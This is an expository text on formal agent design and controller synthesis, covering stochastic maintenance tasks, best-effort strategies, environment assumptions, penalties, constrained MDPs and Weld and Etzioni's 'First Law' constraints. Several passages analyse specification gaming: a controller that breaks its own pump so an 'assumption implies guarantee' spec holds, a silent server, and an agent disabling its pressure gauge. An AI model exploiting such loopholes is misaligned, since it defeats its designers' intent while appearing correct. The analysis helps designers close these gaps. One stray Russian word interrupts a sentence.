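If the designer knows the probabilities, chance can replace the opponent. Papadimitriou (1985) studied games of this kind in *Games against nature*. *Games and Complexity* (1998) describes nature in these games as a player that tosses fair coins to choose its moves, so it does not play to win. The agent then aims to succeed with a high enough probability.

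For maintenance tasks, this gives a stochastic version of the agent design problem: given a number p, is there an agent that avoids B with probability at least p? Suppose that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and write P(e′ | e, α) for its probability. Let V_k(e) be the highest probability with which any agent can avoid B for k more steps from state e. This is always 0 in B. For every other state,

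V₀(e) = 1

V_{k+1}(e) = max over α of Σ P(e′ | e, α) V_k(e′)

where the sum covers all next states e′. As k grows, V_k(e) falls towards the highest probability of avoiding B forever. A computer can find this limit in polynomial time by linear programming if the designer can list the states.

When the environment is history-dependent and the number of actions is limited, the problem is no easier if the environment moves at random than if it is an opponent. The logical form of Papadimitriou's game is *stochastic satisfiability*, in which a player's choices and coin tosses alternately set the variables of a formula. Deciding whether the player can make the formula true with at least a given probability is PSPACE-complete. A construction like Stewart's can turn any such game into a maintenance task, with coin tosses in place of the environment's choices.

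For p = 1, the probabilities turn out to be irrelevant. An agent avoids B with probability 1 exactly when it wins against an opponent who may choose any next state that has positive probability. The proof is short:

- Suppose the opponent can defeat the agent. Then some run of the agent enters B after a finite number of steps, k, and each step has positive probability. The probability of this beginning is the product of k positive numbers, so it is positive too, and the agent fails with at least that probability.
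- Suppose the opponent cannot defeat the agent. Then every finite beginning that enters B has probability 0 under this agent. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so their total probability is also 0.

The argument uses only the fact that a failure occurs at a finite step, and it does not carry over to reaching a goal. An agent that tosses a fair coin until it shows heads will succeed with probability 1, but an opponent who controlled the coin could choose tails forever. Bloem and colleagues warn that a strategy that is optimal against a random player may not win against an opponent. The warning doesn't apply to avoiding failure inside the winning region, where the highest possible probability of avoidance is 1 and any agent that achieves it also wins against an opponent.

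Treating the environment as an opponent is less of an exaggeration than it looks, because a guarantee of avoiding failure already requires the agent to be safe against every possible sequence of moves by the environment. Probabilities become useful when the designer accepts some risk of failure, or when the environment is already in a lost state.

At level 3 of the reactor, for example, the agent can cool, but the heat may still rise to level 4, after which a meltdown is certain. Suppose the heat rises with probability 1 percent at each cooling step and otherwise stays the same. The probability that it is still at level 3 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, after 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 steps. The probability that it stays there forever is zero. But if the operators need only ten steps to shut the plant down by other means, they have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding.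 The backward algorithm marks level 3 as lost in all these cases.

Suppose that cooling at level 3 can also lower the heat to level 2, with probability 4 percent per step. Level 3 is still lost against an opponent, who would raise the heat. If chance decides instead, a fall is four times as likely as a rise, so the reactor reaches the winning region with probability 80 percent, and the agent can then keep it safe forever.

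In any finite, history-independent environment with fixed probabilities, the probability of surviving forever from a lost state is the probability of reaching the winning region before B. From a lost state of rank i in the backward algorithm, every action has some chance of leading to a lower rank. So whatever the agent does, the run reaches B within i steps with probability at least qⁱ, where q is the smallest positive transition probability. A run that never reaches the winning region faces this risk repeatedly, so the probability that it survives forever is zero.

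These numbers are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them, and the probabilities of rare events are hard to measure. Dependence between steps can matter even more than the size of the risk. The figure of 37 percent assumes that every step carries an independent 1 percent risk. If instead 1 percent of pumps are defective and fail at the first step, while the others never fail, the risk at the first step is still 1 percent, but the reactor survives 100 steps with probability 99 percent.

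### Testing whether any run succeeds

The weakest useful standard that needs no probabilities is the optimistic one, which requires only that the agent succeed in at least one possible run. Wooldridge and Dunne studied it for goals, but it also makes sense for avoidance. In the original reactor, an agent can meet this standard from level 3, because the heat may stay there forever, but no agent can meet it from level 4.

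When runs are endless, a design can pass this test by having one successful run and still have zero probability of success. At level 3, for example, the only successful run is the one in which the heat never rises, and it has probability zero if each step carries a 1 percent risk of a rise. The test is more useful for ruling designs out, because if no run avoids the failure states, the design fails under every assumption about the environment's choices that τ allows.

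The calculation resembles the backward algorithm. Starting from the states outside B, the designer repeatedly removes each state from which no action can lead to a remaining state. For the reactor this leaves levels 0 to 3, while the winning region contains only levels 0 to 2.

### Doing the best that is possible

A controller that is certain to win at levels 0 to 2 still needs a rule for level 3, which ordinary synthesis doesn't supply. Bloem and colleagues object that a synthesised system may behave arbitrarily once it is in a state from which it would lose in the worst case, even though the worst case may never occur.

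In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) compare agent strategies by the environments in which they succeed. An environment strategy is a complete rule for the environment's responses, so it produces exactly one run with each agent strategy. One agent strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. An agent strategy is *best-effort* if no other dominates it.

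From level 3, an agent that runs the plant reaches level 4 or 5 and fails against every environment strategy. An agent that cools a thousand times and then runs the plant also fails against every strategy. An agent that always cools succeeds if the heat stays at level 3, so it dominates the other two. Under the pessimistic definition, however, all three agents are equal failures.

Aminof and colleagues call a history winning if the agent can still be sure of success, pending if it can succeed only with luck, and losing if it can no longer succeed. A strategy is best-effort exactly when it keeps the best available value after every history that it can produce. In an avoidance game only the current state matters, so a designer can build such a strategy from two calculations:

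1. In the winning region, choose an action from the permissive strategy.
2. In any other state that passes the optimistic test, choose an action with at least one possible next state that also passes.
3. In the remaining states, choose anything.

This construction always works, so a best-effort strategy always exists. If the agent can win from the start, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. As *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) explains, if the environment's moves happen to make success enforceable, a best-effort strategy enforces it from then on. In the example where the reactor's heat could fall from level 3 to level 2, a best-effort agent would keep the reactor safe after the first fall.

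For requirements in LTL, finding a best-effort strategy is exactly as hard as ordinary synthesis. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) notes that best-effort synthesis does not need the usual first step of checking whether a solution exists. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports that a specialised method is much more efficient than the general one when the designer describes the environment as a planning domain, by listing the actions and their possible effects.

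Best-effort strategies have a serious limitation, because dominance ignores likelihood. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two pumps, and the plant survives if the chosen pump works. Neither choice dominates, since each succeeds in some case where the other fails. Both are best-effort even if one pump fails every week and the other once in a thousand years. A designer who knows the failure rates should use them in the lost states, and can do so without giving up certainty in the winning region.

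A stricter standard would require an agent to satisfy the requirement whenever some sequence of actions would have satisfied it, given what the environment did. *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) studies agents that meet this standard. Sometimes no such agent exists. In the tank with two relief valves, opening the valve that the fault did not block would always have prevented the burst, but no agent can know in advance which one that is, so either choice is best-effort.

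The agent can also ask for help. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Li and others for planes and cars with human operators. The controller compares the environment's behaviour with a strategy that would force a failure, and it alerts the operator when the two match. The alert must come a set number of steps before a possible failure. If the reactor's operator needs two steps' notice, the alarm has to sound at level 3, because at level 4 only one step remains.

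### Assuming that the environment behaves

Engineers more often deal with unlikely events by assuming that they won't happen. The requirement becomes "if the pump works, there is no meltdown", or in general

Ass → Gua

where Ass is the assumption about the environment and Gua is what the agent guarantees. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the agent fails only if the pump works and the core melts anyway.

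Bloem and colleagues illustrate the flaw in this with a coach who promises to win a match, provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by training the team well or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. A reactor controller has the same option if one of its actions, say *overdrive*, breaks the pump. Once the pump is broken, the assumption is false, so the implication is true even if the core melts. This resembles the agent that disabled its pressure gauge, but here the failure set is correct and the loophole is in the assumption.

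The agent can falsify an assumption without touching any equipment. In another example, a server must answer every request at the next step, on the assumption that the client sends infinitely many requests and never repeats one before it gets an answer. The server can meet this specification by never answering, because the client must then break the assumption, either by repeating its request or by sending no more.

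One repair is to accept only assumptions that the environment can satisfy no matter what the agent does. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), require that an assumption be realizable for the environment in this sense, and Aminof and colleagues impose the same condition. It rules out "the pump works", since the agent can break the pump, but allows "the pump breaks only if the agent overdrives it". Under the второй assumption, an agent that overdrives the pump and melts the core has failed, because it has broken its guarantee while the assumption still holds.

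The designer can test an assumption by solving the game with the roles reversed. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) includes a similar check, which finds the positions from which the system can falsify its safety assumptions. But a true and useful assumption can fail such a test merely because it doesn't mention what the agent might do.

Another repair is to interpret the implication more strictly. Tools for GR(1), a widely used fragment of LTL, require the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The silent server now fails, because it leaves a request unanswered before the client has done anything wrong. But the stricter interpretation does not stop the reactor's agent, which breaks the pump first and lets the core melt afterwards.

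A third approach changes the value of each outcome. The table gives the values that Bloem and colleagues use to compare three kinds of synthesis. Only the order of the values within each column matters.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| true | broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| false | kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| false | broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

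If the specification says only that the assumption implies the guarantee, an agent has no reason to keep its guarantee once the assumption is false. Suppose a flight control system assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 or more arrive, it could stop serving all of them and still count as correct. Error-resilient synthesis gives extra credit for keeping the guarantee even when the assumption is false. But when the guarantee is broken, it still ranks a false assumption above a true one, so an agent that cannot keep its guarantee gains by falsifying the assumption. The cooperative ranking removes this incentive by ranking last the case where both the assumption and the guarantee fail.

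Cooperation makes sense when the environment is another program that the designer can influence. In the file game, the agent could be sure of winning only by never opening the file, because the reading program might open it at any step. The two designers could instead agree that the file may be open for writing only after even-numbered steps and for reading only after odd-numbered ones. Each program can then follow its own rule without knowing how the other works, and the agent can write without the file ever being open for reading at the same time.

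Assume-guarantee synthesis, a method by Chatterjee and Henzinger, looks for pairs of programs that together meet both programs' specifications. Each program must also still meet its own specification if the other is replaced with any program that meets the replaced program's specification. If the reading program has a bug and ignores the schedule, the guarantee no longer holds.

Assumptions also need care when combined with best-effort strategies. In an example from Aminof and colleagues, the droid C-3PO has to load boxes at a space port. By the port's rules, he will be dismantled if he stops while boxes are waiting, or if the ship must leave before he has finished. He cannot be sure of surviving until his friends rescue him, but the sensible course is to keep loading.

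If the agent's goal is the implication "if the port follows its rules, the agent survives", idling can look as good as loading. Suppose a port starts with more boxes than the agent can load in one step. If the agent loads some, the port calls the ship away and dismantles the agent, as the rules allow. If the agent loads nothing, the port breaks its own rules and leaves the agent alone, which makes the implication true. Only idling succeeds against this port, so no strategy that starts by loading dominates one that starts by idling. A best-effort strategy for the implication may therefore be one that gets the agent dismantled in every port that follows the rules. The solution is to compare agents only against environment strategies that keep the assumption whatever the agent does, which excludes this port's strategy.

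When no agent can win, a designer can also look for an assumption about the environment that would make winning possible. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann look for a smallest set of environment moves to forbid. For the reactor at level 3, it is enough to forbid the one move in which cooling raises the heat, which gives the engineers a specific requirement for the pump. A minimal set of forbidden moves can be found efficiently, but the corresponding problem for liveness assumptions, such as "the pump eventually restarts", is NP-hard.

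### What one missing move does

All of these methods can fail if the designer leaves a possible event out of the model. Suppose cooling at level 2 of the original reactor can also raise the heat to level 3, and nobody has noticed. The agent follows the permissive strategy computed from the old table. It runs the plant at level 0, the heat goes to level 2, and the agent cools. The heat rises to 3, then to 4, and then the core melts. The agent did only what the strategy permitted at levels 0 and 2, where it still had a choice that mattered.

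With the missing move included, level 2 is lost, because both actions there can now lead to level 3. The winning region shrinks from {0, 1, 2} to {0, 1}. Running the plant at level 0 can lead to level 2, and running it at level 1 leads to level 2 or 3, so the agent can never safely run the plant. With the old table of 17 transitions, which lacked only this move, the agent could produce power safely.

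Checking the proof would not have revealed the mistake, because an engineer confirming that cooling keeps the reactor inside {0, 1, 2} would have to consult the same incomplete table. An assumption would not have helped either, since nobody writes an assumption about an event they haven't thought of.

Resilience offers partial protection. If the designer includes the rise from level 2 to level 3 as a disturbance, level 2 has resilience 1, while levels 0 and 1 can withstand any number of such disturbances because the agent can stay away from level 2. The most resilient agent always cools, which is also the only safe policy in the corrected model. But this works only if the designer thinks to include the rise. Neider and colleagues allow disturbances to lead from any of the agent's states to any other state. If the designer includes them all, a single disturbance can take the reactor from level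 0 to a meltdown, so every winning level has resilience 1 and the ranking doesn't distinguish between them. To use the method, the designer has to assume some limit on how much harm can happen at once, but doesn't need to know how often disturbances occur.

*Robust synthesis* starts from the idea that a small violation of the assumptions should cause only a small violation of the guarantees. As Bloem and colleagues explain, a program can measure both by counting the steps at which a violation occurs, then search for a system with the best worst-case ratio between the two. This suits requirements that allow degrees of failure. If the guarantee is that the temperature stays below 300 °C, a robust controller might exceed the limit for two steps after each pump failure instead of abandoning the limit altogether. A meltdown does not allow degrees of failure, because a single step in B is already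 a complete failure, so the designer would have to apply the method to an earlier, milder condition, such as overheating.

Topcu and others weaken the safety assumptions of a specification as far as they can while a winning strategy still exists, so that the agent relies on as little as possible. In *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2021) let the designer keep several assumptions about the environment, even if they contradict each other. An engineer who is unsure whether cooling at level 2 can raise the heat could then include both possibilities. The agent that always cools wins under both, but it produces no power even if the rise is impossible.

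A monitor can also look for errors while the plant is running, by comparing each step with τ and raising an alarm when τ does not allow the transition. The alarm comes in time only if the agent can still win from the state the plant has reached. If cooling at level 0 unexpectedly raised the heat to level 1, the agent could still win. When cooling at level 2 raises the heat to level 3, the agent has already lost by the time the alarm sounds.

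## Avoiding failure while also achieving a goal

An agent can avoid failure without doing anything useful. In the reactor game, always cooling is a winning strategy for an agent that starts at level 0, and always waiting is one for the file program, but neither agent does the work people wanted from it. A program that searches for winning strategies doesn't favor useful ones, so the designer has to make the useful result part of the task.

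### When doing nothing is safe

Suppose the agent has an action, *wait*, that leaves the environment alone. Waiting forever wins from a given state if the environment can never enter B while the agent only waits. The designer can check this easily by following only the *wait* transitions from that state to see whether any lead to B.

The result can differ between states of the same environment. An agent that has started something dangerous often cannot make it safe by stopping. In the file game, for example, waiting is safe in e0 but not in e2, where the file is already open for writing.

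Inaction is also unsafe when the environment moves towards failure by itself. The fuel in a real reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so somebody has to keep the coolant flowing. Engineers sometimes solve part of this problem by changing the plant, for example by holding the control rods up with electromagnets so that the rods drop into the core if the power fails.

### Reaching a goal before or without failure

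There are two ways to add a set of goal states G to a maintenance task:

- To *reach G and avoid B for ever*, a run must contain a state of G and no state of B at any point.
- To *avoid B until G is reached*, a run must contain a state of G and no state of B before it. Anything may happen afterwards.

A power station needs the first kind of task. The second would suit a space probe that dives into a planet's atmosphere to measure it, since the probe only has to send its data before it burns up.

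Di Stasio and Vardi (2026), in *Rabin Games Revisited*, give an algorithm for the second kind. It starts from the goal states and works backwards. In each round, it adds every state outside B in which some action of the agent is sure to lead into the set built so far. In the notation used here, this is

R₀ = G \ B

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {e ∈ E \ B : ∅ ≠ τ(e, α) ⊆ Rᵢ for some α ∈ Ac}

The agent can succeed from exactly the states in the final set. The algorithm is the attractor computation with the roles exchanged, because the agent is now the player forcing a visit to the goal. It also takes linear time if it keeps counters. The condition that τ(e, α) is not empty did not matter for avoidance, but it matters here because a run that stops early never reaches its goal.

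To achieve its goal and avoid B forever, the agent must reach a goal state in W, the winning region for avoidance alone, because the environment could force a failure from any other goal state. The designer therefore computes W first, then runs the same algorithm with G ∩ W in place of G. The agent forces a visit to a state in G ∩ W and follows the permissive strategy from then on.

The two tasks differ in the reactor game if the goal is to run the plant a certain number of times. Running is an action, so the designer adds a monitor that counts the runs so far. These are the numbers that the agent can guarantee from level 0:

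| Task | Run once | Run twice | Run three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoid meltdown until the goal is reached | yes | yes | no |
| reach the goal and avoid meltdown for ever | yes | no | no |

If the agent has to avoid failure only until it reaches its goal, it can run the plant twice in a row. The heat is then at level 2, 3 or 4, so the core has not melted when the agent reaches the goal. But from level 3 or 4, the environment can force a meltdown soon afterwards.

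An agent that must avoid meltdown forever can run the plant only when the heat is at level 0. After one run, the heat is at level 1 or 2. The environment can hold it there however long the agent cools, so the agent stays safe but may never be able to run the plant again.

### When the agent can keep trying

Whether the agent gets a second run depends on whether the environment is treated as an opponent. Suppose it is not, and that each cooling step at level 1 or 2 lowers the heat by one level with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. From level 2, the agent needs 20 cooling steps on average to return to level 0. From level 1, the probability that the heat has not fallen after 50 steps is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, and it approaches 0 as the steps continue. The agent therefore gets a second run and a third with probability 1, without having to leave the winning region.

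An opponent could still prevent the second run, because the heat may never fall, just as the coin may never show heads. The probability of either is zero.

The chance of success has to stay above some fixed positive number. If the pump wore out, its probability of lowering the heat from level 1 might start at 0.1 and halve at each later step. The heat would then have less than a 20 percent chance of ever falling.

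If the probabilities are fixed, the designer doesn't need to know their values to find out where the agent can succeed with probability 1. The calculation starts with X = W and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Find the states in X from which some possible path leads to a goal state in X, using only actions whose possible next states all lie in X.
2. Remove the other states from X.

From any state that remains, the agent can attempt such a path without risk. Each attempt has at least some minimum chance of success, and if it fails, the agent is still in X and can try again.

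### Combined, disjunctive and Boolean tasks

Wooldridge and Dunne added mixed tasks to the agent design problem. In their *combined* design problem, an agent must achieve some state of affairs while maintaining an invariant. In their *disjunctive* design problem, the designer supplies several goals, each with its own invariant, and on every run the agent must achieve one of the goals while maintaining that goal's invariant.

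An agent may be able to guarantee a disjunctive task without being able to guarantee any one of its parts. Suppose a drone must either deliver a parcel to the north depot without entering the airport's zone or deliver it to the south depot without entering the army's zone. If the wind always leaves at least one of these routes open, the drone can always complete one of the two deliveries, but nobody can say beforehand which one. Flying through the airport's zone to the north depot would not count, even if the drone stayed out of the army's zone.

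*Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) contains a similar game without invariants. Eve, the player with the goals, can force visits to at least two target sets, but which ones depends on a single choice her opponent makes during the game. If she has to name her targets before the game starts, she can guarantee only one. In a version where the opponent makes every move, Eve is still certain to visit a target set, but she cannot say in advance which one.

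Dunne, Laurence and Wooldridge allowed a task to be any Boolean combination of achievement and maintenance. Laurence and colleagues explain that each environment state belongs to at most one variable, and that a variable xᵢ is true for a run if any of its states occurs in that run. The task is a formula Ψ that the variables must satisfy. Achievement is Ψ = x, maintenance is Ψ = ¬x, and a task that combines them is Ψ = x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. The variables don't record the order of events, so "avoid B until G is reached" also requires a monitor or a rule that the run ends at G.

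The six-state environment in which no action may be repeated shows why combined tasks can be awkward. An agent can reach e2 by performing α0 and then α2, but α2 is also the action that leads from e2 to e3. If the task is to visit both e2 and e3, an agent that takes this route has already used α2 and may be unable to reach e3. By contrast, the task of visiting e1 or e2 needs no planning, because performing α1 at the start is always enough.

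Laurence and colleagues report that, in history-dependent environments, designing an agent for a combination of tasks has the same complexity as designing one for simple achievement. This holds for any fixed formula combining the tasks that is not always true or always false. The result is unsurprising, since the transition rule already depends on the whole run and can evaluate the formula along the way.

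Combinations make much more difference in deterministic, history-independent environments, where a simple task only requires finding a path. If the formula is part of the input, the problem becomes NP-complete. For example, an agent might pass through a corridor of 30 rooms, leaving each by the left or the right door. Variable xᵢ is true if the agent takes the left door in room i. The agent can give the variables any values, so finding a successful run means finding values that satisfy an arbitrary formula, which is the standard NP-complete problem. The problem is no harder than that, because a successful run never needs to be very long and a computer can check it quickly.

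The difficulty comes from the number of variables. A monitor can record which variables are already true, and the designer can then search for a path as usual. Three variables give 8 possible records, but 30 give more than a billion. If the environment chose the door in every second room, finding a strategy would be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### Penalties instead of forbidden states

Many designers measure the goal and the danger on one scale. The agent receives a reward for useful work and a penalty for entering B, and it chooses the strategy with the highest expected total. The penalties can reflect how bad each failure is, which a failure set cannot do.

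Penalising failure also allows the agent to risk failure in exchange for reward. Suppose running the plant in a certain state gains 10 and has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a meltdown, which carries a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is 5, so an agent that maximises expected reward will run the plant in that state. If it does this 200 times, the probability of at least one meltdown is about 63 percent. An agent with a failure set would refuse to run the plant in that state every time if it had a safe alternative.

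Raising the penalty lowers the highest risk the agent will accept. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the agent would refuse a 0.5 percent chance of failure but accept any chance below 1 in 100,000. An infinite penalty doesn't help if every option carries some risk, because every option then has an expected value of minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion risk to certain failure.

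Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a distant failure. To keep the total of an endless run finite, designers often multiply a reward or penalty that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 at step 50 weighs 1,000 × 0.9^50, or about 5, so an agent would accept a certain meltdown at step 50 in return for a gain of 10 now. For the conveyor belt that ends in a furnace after a hundred steps, the same penalty weighs less than 0.03. With γ = 0.99, the penalty weighs about 605 at step 50 but less than 7 at step 500.

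Supporters of penalties can fairly reply that, in a finite environment with fixed probabilities, some penalty is always high enough to make the agent avoid B whenever it starts in the winning region. If the designer discounts future gains, their total is limited even over an endless run. There are only finitely many strategies that assign one action to each state, so those that can fail have a smallest discounted chance of failure. A penalty that outweighs all possible gains even at that chance has the same effect as a prohibition.

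To set such a penalty, however, the designer has to know how small the chance of failure might be. With a failure set, the designer only needs to know which next states are possible.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and danger apart. An ordinary Markov decision process is a history-independent environment with known probabilities and a reward r for each action. The constrained version also has a cost c for each action, and the agent has to

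maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(eₜ, αₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(eₜ, αₜ)] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value and d is the designer's limit. If the designer can list the states, linear programming finds the best strategy in polynomial time.

Suppose an action has a cost of 1 when it first takes the environment into B and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total cost is the probability that the agent ever fails, so the designer can specify the acceptable risk directly instead of guessing a penalty that might produce it.

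The best strategy may require the agent to randomize between actions. Take the earlier choice, made only once, between a safe action that gains nothing and a risky one that gains 10 and fails with probability 0.5 percent. If the probability of failure may not exceed 0.1 percent, the agent should take the risk with probability one fifth, for an expected gain of 2. No penalty for failure would guarantee this behaviour, because the agent would always take the risk if the penalty were below 2,000, never take it if the penalty were above 2,000, and have no preference at exactly 2,000.

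The constraint covers the average over all possible runs, which leaves a good deal open:

- An agent with a limit of 1 percent may be careful on 99 runs out of 100 and cause certain failure on the other one. If costs vary in size, a limit of 1 also allows a cost of 1,000 on one run in a thousand.
- If the designer discounts the cost, late failures almost disappear from the total. With γ = 0.9, a certain meltdown at step 50 has an expected cost of about 0.005, which is within a limit of 0.01.

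The risk-counting monitor described earlier is stricter than this, because it limits the agent's risk on each run. If d is 0 and the designer doesn't discount the cost, the constraint becomes a maintenance task again, since an agent that fails with probability zero also wins against an opponent.

### The First Law of Robotics

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn part of this law into constraints a planning program could obey. They imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

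Their main constraint, *dont-disturb*, takes a logical condition C, such as "the file exists or a copy is on tape". Anything that satisfies C at the start must still satisfy it after every action. This is a maintenance task whose failure set depends on the starting state. If everyone can already read a confidential file, the agent doesn't have to protect it, but it must not expose any others.

Defining the constraint relative to the start means that no set of these constraints can contradict itself. For example, dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P) together simply forbid the agent to change P. (Weld and Etzioni write this as a single constraint on "P and not P". On their own definition that constraint forbids nothing, because "P and not P" is never true at the start.)

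The planner checks each new action against the constraints before it adds the action to a plan. If an effect of the action might break one, the planner has four options:

1. *Disavow* the effect, if it was already true at the start.
2. *Confront* it, if it occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false.
3. *Evade* it, by satisfying the constraint in another way.
4. *Refuse* the action and look for a different one.

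The agent with the full disk has only the last two options, because the file already exists and deletion removes it unconditionally. The agent can copy the file to tape before deleting it, or leave the file alone.

A weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only at the end of the plan. An agent that decompresses files to search them should compress them again afterwards, but it may leave a file decompressed if its goal requires that. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb strictly above the user's goal, and the goal strictly above restore. An agent asked to free disk space must therefore refuse if the only way to do so is to delete unsaved work.

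They preferred constraints to utility functions partly because constraints can require less computation. An agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule, whereas an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine all of them. They admitted that constraints can express less than utility functions. Achieving some goals uses up resources that no one can restore, and a rule to use as little as possible would again make the agent search through every plan.

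Their agent also works in an unusually convenient world, where it knows the initial state completely, every action has a predictable result, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. An agent that does nothing there satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so refusing a task is always safe. Weld and Etzioni recognised that these constraints leave out the second half of Asimov's law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction. They considered extending the constraints to harm that other people cause, but worried that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

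### When every option carries some risk

Absolute prohibitions are hardest to defend when refusing is no longer safe. The winning region may then be empty, as with the reactor whose pump can fail at any step, and the failure set gives no basis for preferring an action that fails once in a billion years to one that fails tomorrow.

One reply is to leave very unlikely events out of the model, for example any with a probability below one in a million per action. The prohibition then works as before, but the omitted risks can still add up. An agent that takes a thousand actions a day, each with a risk just under the threshold, has about a two in three chance of failing within three years. The designer therefore has to account for how long the agent will operate when setting the threshold.

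Another reply is to minimise the probability of failure first and use the goal only to break ties. This keeps the ranking that Weld and Etzioni wanted and works even if no option is safe. But exact ties are rare, so in practice the goal would hardly ever affect what the agent does. An agent choosing between risks of 1.000 and 1.001 in a million would take the lower risk, even if that meant giving up all useful work.

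A limit on the probability of failure avoids both difficulties, because the agent can pursue its goal freely as long as the probability stays below the limit. But somebody has to choose the limit, which means deciding how much risk the work is worth. Supporters of penalties can fairly say that a limit still requires the trade-off they make openly.

Prohibitions can also conflict with each other. Suppose a failed pump leaves the operators with two options: vent radioactive steam or let the core melt. If both outcomes are in the failure set B, every strategy fails, and B doesn't distinguish venting from the far worse meltdown. Ranking the prohibitions solves this case, because the agent can violate the lower-ranked one when it can't obey both. But the designer needs numbers, rather than just a ranking, to specify what chance of meltdown would justify a small release of steam. Weld and Etzioni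 left open whether an agent could handle such trade-offs without the computationally demanding methods of decision theory.

These objections are much weaker inside a winning region, where the agent can use expected reward to choose among the permitted actions. The prohibition rules out only the gains that require taking risks, and the designer can calculate those gains before deciding whether to keep the prohibition.

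## Restoring a condition after it has been broken

People often describe a condition as maintained even though it sometimes fails. A thermostat maintains a room's temperature by turning the heater on after the room gets too cold, and a cleaner maintains an office that gets dirty every day. A failure set B cannot express this kind of maintenance directly, because a run fails permanently the first time it enters B.

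### Two formulas for "maintain"

Let c be a condition, such as "the room is warm enough". The two meanings of "maintain c" in temporal logic are:

- G c, which means that c holds at every step. This is an ordinary maintenance task.
- G F c, which means that at every step, c either holds or will hold later. The condition may fail any number of times, but it always becomes true again.

The looser meaning, G F c, is useful to an agent only if c can become true again after it fails. This is possible when a room gets too cold, since a heater can warm it, but not when a reactor core melts. If c can never become true again, G F c holds only on runs where c never fails, so it is equivalent to G c.

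G F c is a liveness property, so it sets no deadline. A thermostat that waited a year before turning the heater on would satisfy it. Baral, Eiter and colleagues argue in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* that the formula is also often too strong. Suppose a customer service department has to keep its inbox empty. If new messages keep arriving faster than a diligent agent can answer them, the inbox never becomes empty and G F c is false. It is also false for an agent that never answers anything. The formula cannot be used to distinguish the two agents because it refers only to the sequence of states and does not represent whether the agent or the environment caused each change.

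### Returning within k undisturbed steps

Baral and colleagues separate the agent's actions from outside events, which they call exogenous actions. The two need not alternate, so several outside events may occur between one agent action and the next. The agent chooses each action based only on the current state.

Let D be the set of desired states. The designer finds every state that can occur when the agent follows its strategy and outside events happen wherever the model allows them. The strategy *k-maintains* D if, from each of these states, the agent is sure to reach D within k of its own actions, provided that no outside event interrupts it. If one does, the count restarts from the new state. The designer has already checked that state too, so the agent again has a route to D of at most k actions.

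This differs from the resilience of a state, which is based on how many disturbances an agent can survive in total. An agent that k-maintains D can recover from any number of outside events, as long as the pauses between them are long enough.

An example from the same paper has two buffers, each with room for three objects. Outside events put objects into the first buffer. The agent can move an object from either buffer to the other, or process an object in the second buffer, which removes it. The desired condition c is that the first buffer is empty. No agent can guarantee G F c here, because a new object may arrive after each one the agent moves.

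However, the agent can 6-maintain the condition. In the worst case both buffers are full, so the agent has to process three objects to make room and move three across, which takes six steps. No smaller k works, even if both buffers are empty at the start. An agent that always left some space in the second buffer would still have to process three objects during the longest repair.

The value of k depends on the condition:

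- To empty both buffers, the agent needs nine steps if both are full. If they start empty and it never keeps more than one object in the second buffer, it needs only seven.
- To have at most two objects in the first buffer again and again, the agent needs no pause at all. Nothing can arrive while that buffer is full, so the agent always gets a chance to move something out.
- No k is large enough for the condition that the first buffer is empty and the second is full, because the agent cannot create objects.

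For a fixed k, the requirement is a safety property, because any violation shows after k undisturbed steps outside D. A monitor can turn it into an ordinary failure set. The monitor counts the agent's steps from one state outside D to another, resets to zero after each external event or visit to D, and marks a failure if the count reaches k. The designer also has to treat stopping outside D as a failure, and the state has to show which changes were external. The backward algorithm can then find a strategy, although the monitor multiplies the number of states.

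### How the algorithm finds a strategy

Baral and colleagues give an algorithm that doesn't need the extra states. Another of their examples could describe a robot that has to return to its dock. The long route takes three moves, and the short one takes two but passes the top of a staircase, where somebody may knock the robot down the stairs, which it cannot climb.

The algorithm keeps an estimate, for each state, of how many undisturbed steps the agent needs to reach D. The estimate starts at 0 for states in D and at 1 for all others. The algorithm then raises the estimates according to these rules until nothing changes:

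1. The estimate for an action is one more than the highest estimate among its possible next states.
2. The estimate for a state outside D is the lowest estimate among the agent's actions there.
3. A state is hopeless if its estimate exceeds k, or if it is outside D and the agent has no action there.
4. If an outside event can lead from a state to a hopeless one, the first state is hopeless too, even if it is in D.

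If a starting state turns out to be hopeless, no strategy works. Otherwise, the agent can always take an action with the lowest estimate.

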